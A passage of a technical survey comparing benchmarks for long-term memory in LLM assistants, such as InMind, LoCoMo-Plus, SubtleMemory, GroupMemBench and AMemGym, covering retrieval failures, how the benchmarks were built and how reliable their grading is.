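Most of the tests described so far ask questions whose answers a program can compute or an annotator can look up. Ordinary conversation rarely works that way. Suppose Priya and her brother Arjun share a chat with an assistant, which over two months contains these messages:

- Priya mentions that their father "isn't great with stairs any more".
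- The assistant suggests a karaoke bar, and she replies "oh, Dad would love that", meaning the opposite.
- In March she says she is tired of Thai food, but in May she orders it twice.
- Arjun writes that "the usual place" is fine with him. His usual place is not Priya's.

Priya then asks the assistant to book a table for their father's birthday.

To compute the right answer, a program needs a known vocabulary of relations. The example of Vera's business trips needed only a few, such as which country a city is in, but few designers would think to include one for trouble with stairs. The facts also have to be explicit, but Priya's karaoke reply states the opposite of what she means. Finally, the question needs one correct reply or a complete list of them, which is hard to provide when many restaurants would suit Priya's father and many others would not.

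The remark about stairs may matter most, yet nobody asks about it, and the booking request doesn't resemble it.

### Memories that matter though nobody asks for them

*Keep It InMind* tests such cases with the InMind benchmark. In one task, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons usually contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but the two messages share no words or subject. In another, a cat owner asks whether lilies, many of which are poisonous to cats, would make a good centrepiece.

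The team started from passages in public sources, such as US food-safety and workplace-safety guidance. They used language models to turn these into 1,000 candidate tasks, each with a personal fact, a direct question about it and an indirect question whose answer the fact should change. The team discarded 700 candidates because an ordinary search could match the fact to the indirect question. After checks for conflicts and expert review, 113 remained, and experts wrote 12 more.

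Each fact appears in the middle of a LongMemEval history, and 38 more sessions follow before the two questions. In a control run, the answer model, GPT-5-mini, receives the fact along with the indirect question. The table shows the results with the larger of two embedding models. The xMemory in the table is a research system, not Petrov and colleagues' product of the same name.

| System | Direct question correct | Fact reached the answer model for the indirect question | Indirect question correct |
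|---|---|---|---|
| Control: fact supplied | not tested | 100% | 84.0% |
| Plain embedding retrieval | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| MemoryOS | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| A-Mem | 100.0% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| A-RAG | 93.6% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Mem0 | 76.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| xMemory | 91.2% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0% | 2.4% | 5.6% |

The six memory systems had usually kept the fact, since most could repeat it on request, and the model could usually identify why it mattered. But searches for the indirect question rarely returned it. Even the low scores in the last column probably overstate how often memory helped. With plain retrieval, the search supplied the fact in 8 of the 125 tasks, but the model answered 20 correctly, so at least 12 correct answers came without it. For example, the model may have warned that macarons contain nuts, as it would for any user.

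Searching for longer didn't help. A-RAG can take up to fifteen steps, but a query such as "what could make lilies dangerous for this user?" is no more similar to the stored fact than the original question is. The agent needs to search for "does the user keep a cat?", but it would only think of that query if it already suspected that a cat was the problem.

A much simpler design did far better, answering 68.8% of the indirect questions correctly. After each session, GPT-5-mini rewrote a single Markdown file of at most 200 lines, and the answer model received the whole file with every question. This worked because the relevant fact and the question appeared together in the model's input. MemoryOS also gives the answer model a user profile with every question, but the profile rarely contained the decisive fact. A 200-line file eventually fills up, so a person or a program has to choose which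 facts to keep.

These results don't show how often assistants make such mistakes, because InMind kept only tasks that defeat similarity search. GPT-5-mini also judged its own answers, and the scoring has no penalty for unnecessary warnings, so an assistant that brought up the user's allergies in every reply could do well. Neither problem could plausibly explain a 68-point gap. But the difference between 14.4% and 16.0% is only two tasks, so InMind can't rank the systems reliably.

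### Goals mentioned in passing

The benchmark in *Locomo-Plus* uses remarks that reveal a person's goals, values or circumstances. In one example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want to avoid distractions. Much later, they ask whether to start a new TV series that everyone is talking about.

A factual question has one correct answer. Here the earlier remark sets a constraint c, and the correct replies form a set:

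A_c = {a : a is consistent with c}.

An LLM judge decides whether a reply acknowledges or adapts to an earlier remark. "Save it for after the exam" and "perhaps one episode as a reward" could both qualify, but "Yes, it's excellent" would not.

Language models wrote the remarks and the later requests. The team removed pairs with similar wording, had people check that each request depended on its remark, and inserted the remaining pairs into LoCoMo's conversations. The last four rows of the table use GPT-4o as the underlying model.

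| System | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole history | 71.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Embedding retrieval | 45.3% | 15.6% |
| A-Mem | 59.6% | 17.2% |
| Mem0 | 57.2% | 15.8% |
| SeCom | 57.5% | 14.9% |

Search can't be the whole problem, because the models given the whole history had the remark in their input. In InMind's control run, by contrast, the model didn't have to pick the relevant fact out of a long conversation.

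Newer systems do much better, according to the papers that introduce them. *T-Mem* (2026) reports that its scores on the two benchmarks differ by only 5.45 points, which it attributes mainly to "associative triggers" stored with the memories. *JustMem* (2026) reports 62.59% on LoCoMo-Plus's 401 questions, compared with 31.67% for MemOS, the best baseline.

*Keep It InMind* objects to tests in which a language model invents the connection between a remark and a later request. Models tend to invent connections they find natural, so these tests may leave out connections that models miss. For this reason, InMind takes most of its connections from public documents. The low early scores on LoCoMo-Plus suggest a limit to this objection, since a model may not notice a connection in a long conversation even if it could have invented it.

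Sarcasm like Priya's remains largely untested. LoCoMo-Plus does not model emotional dynamics, and it also leaves out how people's beliefs change over time.

### Near-identical memories

Preferences are hard to store partly because people express similar ones in different situations. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SubtleMemory*, test whether systems keep such statements apart. One of their starting facts is that a user called Bonita prefers Japanese minimalist interior design. They create variants of each fact and spread them over separate conversations. The variants in a set can be related in three ways, illustrated here with invented details:

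- **Complementary:** Bonita also likes low oak furniture, so a renovation plan should use both facts.
- **Nuanced:** She wants the minimalist style at home but not in her office, so the plan depends on the room.
- **Contradictory:** She elsewhere says that she dislikes minimalist rooms, and nothing shows which statement holds. The assistant should point out the conflict instead of silently choosing.

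The benchmark has 1,522 questions and tasks based on ten histories, which average about 236 sessions and 212,000 tokens. On the 815 that concern general knowledge rather than the user, GPT-5.4 scored 1.23% without history and 95.46% with the relevant evidence, so it could rarely succeed by guessing.

These are some of the results with GPT-5.4 as the answer model. OpenClaw is an agent that can run with different memory systems.

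| System | Complementary | Nuanced | Contradictory | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant sessions supplied | 82.8% | 94.6% | 68.7% | 85.4% |
| Mem0 in OpenClaw | 66.5% | 85.8% | 45.6% | 71.3% |
| A-Mem | 59.6% | 84.2% | 50.4% | 70.0% |
| EverMemOS in OpenClaw | 67.0% | 87.5% | 32.6% | 69.1% |
| MemOS | 54.0% | 74.0% | 23.9% | 56.8% |

Contradictions were the hardest category for every system in the table, and also for the answer model when it was given the right sessions. With the weaker model gpt-oss-120b, supplying those sessions gave 41.6% on contradictions, compared with 40.6% for Mem0, so a better memory would hardly have helped that model on them.

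When facts conflict, MemoryAgentBench gives newer ones priority, so a system that always prefers the latest statement gets those answers right. The same system would probably lose points on SubtleMemory's contradictions. In real conversation, it is often unclear whether a person has changed their mind or is being inconsistent, as with Priya and Thai food.

### Several people in one conversation

Most memory benchmarks have one user, so it never matters who is asking. In a group, the same question can have different answers for different people. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "token", which means a piece of text to someone working on language models and a login credential to someone designing a system.

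Their benchmark simulates workplace chats in finance, technology, healthcare and manufacturing, with 120,000 messages in all. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) reuses the data and reports 745 questions. Each question comes from a particular member of the group.

| System | Changed decisions | Ambiguous terms | Abstention | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
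| Hindsight | 17.8% | 37.7% | 77.1% | 46.0% |
| BM25 | 25.2% | 14.2% | 78.0% | 43.2% |
| HippoRAG | 27.1% | 30.2% | 75.2% | 39.7% |
| Embedding retrieval | 23.4% | 21.7% | 75.2% | 38.0% |
| A-Mem | 22.4% | 26.4% | 67.9% | 35.1% |
| MemGPT | 17.8% | 20.8% | 78.0% | 28.2% |
| Mem0 | 4.7% | 11.3% | 82.6% | 25.7% |

Yang, Lai and colleagues blame two habits from single-user design. Memory systems use a person's identity to separate stores, not to interpret what that person says. They also tend to resolve conflicting statements by replacing one, even when two colleagues disagree. Most errors occurred because the search missed the necessary message, but accuracy on ambiguous terms mostly stayed below 40% even when the search found the right one.

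The low scores partly reflect how the team chose the questions. A retrieval-based agent tried each one, and if it succeeded, a language model made the question harder. The team kept only questions that the agent failed. An accuracy of 46.0% therefore doesn't estimate how well a system would do in an ordinary office chat. The systems also used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, to write their memories, although GPT-5 answered the questions.

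### Does inference belong in a memory test?

Petrov and colleagues object to memory questions that depend on inference. They cite LoCoMo's question about John's finances, described earlier, and another that asks whether a speaker named Caroline would be likely to have Dr. Seuss books on her bookshelf. The reference answer is yes, because she collects classic children's books. The evidence is her remark that she has lots of children's books, including classics. Petrov and colleagues argue that nobody stated either answer, so the questions test reasoning and favour systems that reason better over systems that keep more reliable records.

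*Locomo-Plus* takes the opposite view, arguing that in real conversation, earlier remarks often limit which replies are sensible, even when no one asks for a fact. If an assistant could quote Priya's remark about the stairs but still booked a table on the second floor, she would reasonably say it had forgotten.

The two LoCoMo questions differ in how well they support the objection. Anyone who knows that Dr. Seuss wrote famous children's books can see why Caroline might own some. John's remark that his children have so much while others don't is a much weaker basis for judging his wealth. A person of modest means could say the same, so the question would be a poor one even in a test of reasoning.

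An oracle run can settle much of the dispute, because it gives the answer model Caroline's remark directly and shows whether the model can then draw the inference. InMind does this for all its tasks. The model missed 16% of them in the control run, so roughly that much of the difficulty is not due to memory. A benchmark can therefore include inference and still measure memory, though narrow factual questions are better for finding the exact step at which a fact was lost.

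When a system draws an inference also matters. If it concludes that John is wealthy as soon as it receives a remark suggesting this, and stores the conclusion as a fact, it may repeat the guess for months. Storing only the remark is safer, but the system then has to retrieve it when it is relevant, which InMind shows can be difficult.

### What the information argument proves

Petrov and colleagues use the inequality introduced earlier to argue against summaries:

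I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X).

The stored version Z can't give more information about a future answer A than the original history X does. This limit applies to schemas as much as to summaries, because both are computed from X alone.

Suppose a schema for restaurant bookings has fields for the date, the number of guests and the cuisine. Before anyone reads the chat, Priya's father is equally likely to need step-free access or not, and her remark that he has trouble with stairs settles the question. The history therefore contains one bit of information about the answer. If the schema's fields reveal nothing about his mobility, the stored record contains zero bits. A one-sentence summary that mentioned his trouble with stairs would keep the whole bit but might lose the number of guests. The inequality applies equally to both formats, and the loss depends on which details each one keeps.

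Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that extraction commits to one interpretation and that the system can't later recover the ones it rejected. They argue that intermediate checks reduce this risk:

H(Y | X, C) ≤ H(Y | X),

where H measures uncertainty, Y is the record that the schema calls for and C is the result of the checks. This is also true, but if the checks are computed from X alone, the two sides are equal. Such checks can still help a fallible model read the text correctly, but they add no information. Nor does certainty about Y help with a question that falls outside the schema.

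Keeping the original text makes the two sides of the first inequality equal, so nothing is lost in writing. But the answer model usually sees only the retrieved text R, and for a given question

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; Z).

This second loss can be large. When InMind's plain retrieval searched the original conversation, the decisive fact reached the answer model in only 6.4% of tasks, even with the larger embedding model. The mathematics shows that information can be lost at every step, but finding where most of it is lost requires measurement.

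A system can keep the text alongside a schema, so that it doesn't lose facts the schema has no field for. The schema helps most when its designer knows what questions people will ask, and designers are least likely to know this in open-ended conversation. Petrov and colleagues don't claim that a schema is best for every use.

### Generated and real dialogue

Language models wrote most of the conversations in these tests. GroupMemBench's generator puts a mistake, an outdated reference or a digression in about 5% of messages to make the chats less tidy. About a quarter of replies disagree with or only partly accept an earlier point, and about a fifth of messages contain flaws such as typos or unfinished sentences.

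Yang, Lai and colleagues compared the generated chats with a month of their own real group chats. GPT-5 rated both on six qualities, including naturalness and coherence, and scored them about equally on most. This is weak evidence of realism, because GPT-5 also wrote the generated chats and may favour its own text. The ratings also assess how the text reads, not whether people in the generated chats repeat themselves, drop plans or rely on shared knowledge as often as real colleagues do.

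Long collections of real conversation are scarce. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five dialogue benchmarks and classes only one, RealTalk, as entirely real. RealTalk's conversations average about 17,000 tokens, much shorter than the histories in LongMemEval-S.

Real logs of agents at work are easier to obtain. AMA-Bench uses such logs from six areas, including web browsing, software engineering and games. Annotators with research experience wrote the questions for each log, and a second annotator checked them. Another part of the benchmark uses simulated worlds, where a program computes the answers and can make the logs as long as needed.

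Many memory systems did worse on AMA-Bench than a model that simply read the log, even though they often beat this baseline on dialogue. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the way these systems compress text suits chat, which is repetitive, but removes essential details from logs. A good score on conversations may therefore not carry over to other kinds of agent history.

### From answering questions to doing tasks

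A system that can't answer a question about a fact will probably not act on it either, but a system that can answer may still fail to act on it. On InMind, A-Mem with the larger embedding model answered every direct question correctly and BM25 answered only 53.6%, but both scored 9.6% on the indirect questions. In MERIT, too, agents often had the current value in the retrieved text but failed to use it.

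Xiang and colleagues found the same problem even when all the relevant memories were available. Across five memory systems, answers averaged only 50.5% correct. Asking the model to reconsider the memories before replying lowered this to 48.9%.

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory with tasks instead of questions. Each of its 701 tasks has several parts, which the agent completes in separate sessions. In a shopping task, the agent may buy a television in one session and a stand in another, so it has to remember the television's size to choose a stand that fits. In a travel task, people join a trip one at a time, and one of them might want a hotel rated at least two levels above another traveller's. Other tasks involve web searches that add one condition at a time, and proofs from mathematics and physics papers in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

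He and colleagues report that agents with nearly perfect scores on benchmarks such as LoCoMo completed few of these tasks. High LoCoMo scores therefore don't predict success here, but memory may not be the cause, because an agent can also fail a long task through poor planning or reasoning. *Harness the Memory* repeated the 270 travel tasks using the small model Qwen3-8B with several memory methods. All of them scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit. The agent is too weak for a useful comparison of the methods. Giving the agent the necessary facts directly would show how much it could gain from a perfect memory.

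Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* describes a benchmark with 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping. A language model plays a customer who may be impatient or give incomplete details. The agent has to follow the company's procedures, such as checking whether a customer is eligible before making a change. For tasks that change a database, software compares its final state with the correct one. An LLM judge grades the other tasks and the customer's experience.

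The agent attempts each task five times. With GPT-5.1 and no memory, it succeeded on all five attempts for about 30% of the travel tasks. An agent could score only 30% on this measure and still succeed on most attempts. If every task had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, p⁵ = 0.30 would mean p ≈ 0.79.

Microsoft expects memory to make agents more consistent, but its announcement gives results only for the agent without memory. STATE-Bench also differs from most tests in this report because it measures whether an agent gets better at a procedure with experience, rather than whether it remembers what a particular customer said.

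### Structured facts beneath free conversation

Supporters of structured tests can reply that open-ended tests are more realistic but give less certain results. On LoCoMo-Plus, the agreement score was 0.90 between the two human annotators, but 0.80 and 0.82 between the LLM judge and each annotator. The judge isn't always wrong when it disagrees with the annotators. In one case, a speaker had said she ran a charity race on Saturday, but the reference answer gave Sunday. Both annotators followed the reference and marked "Saturday" wrong, while the judge checked the conversation and accepted it.

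Uncertain grading matters less when the effect is large. A few wrong judgements could not produce InMind's gap between 84.0% and 16.0%, but they could easily reverse the order of two systems that are a few points apart.

*AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) combines computed answers with free conversation. It starts with a fictional user and the questions that person might ask. A language model identifies the variables an assistant would have to know to answer each question well, such as the user's level of experience, and each variable has a few possible values. The model then generates life events that change the values, and writes a suitable answer to each question for every relevant combination of values.

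A second language model plays the user. It opens each session with a prepared sentence that hints at some of the current values, then talks freely with the assistant. At regular intervals, the assistant answers multiple-choice questions whose correct options depend on the current values. Human annotators gave the prepared sentences an average score of 99.1% for conveying the intended information. They also found that the simulated user stayed consistent with the planned facts in 99.2% of the items they checked.

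The score corrects for guessing and for mistakes that have nothing to do with memory:

memory score = (S − S_random) / (S_max − S_random),

where S is the assistant's accuracy, S_random is the accuracy of random guessing, and S_max is the assistant's accuracy when it receives the correct values. If these are 50%, 20% and 80%, the memory score is 0.5.

This design also addresses a weakness of recorded histories. In real use, an assistant's replies affect what the user says next, but in most benchmarks the assistant reads a conversation it had no part in. Cheng and colleagues tested each system both in live conversation and on recordings of GPT-4.1's conversations.

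| Memory, with GPT-4.1 mini | Live | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts, best live setting | 0.291 | 0.253 |
| Extracted facts, retrieving fewer memories | 0.275 | 0.273 |
| Raw retrieval | 0.227 | 0.241 |
| Whole history in context | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| Notes kept in context | 0.172 | 0.199 |

The setting that scored best in live conversation came fourth of ten on the recordings, so a developer who relied on recordings would have chosen a different one. Many of the differences are only one or two hundredths, and some of the reordering may be chance. The extracted facts scored higher than raw retrieval in both live and recorded conversation, unlike in the comparison by Zhou, Wang and colleagues. Most of the language models the team tested without a memory system scored about the same either way, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 0.269 to 0.204.

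AMemGym lets the wording of a conversation vary freely, but its meaning still comes from a fixed list of variables. A simulated user could hint at trouble with stairs in many ways, but only if the generator had already included mobility in that list.
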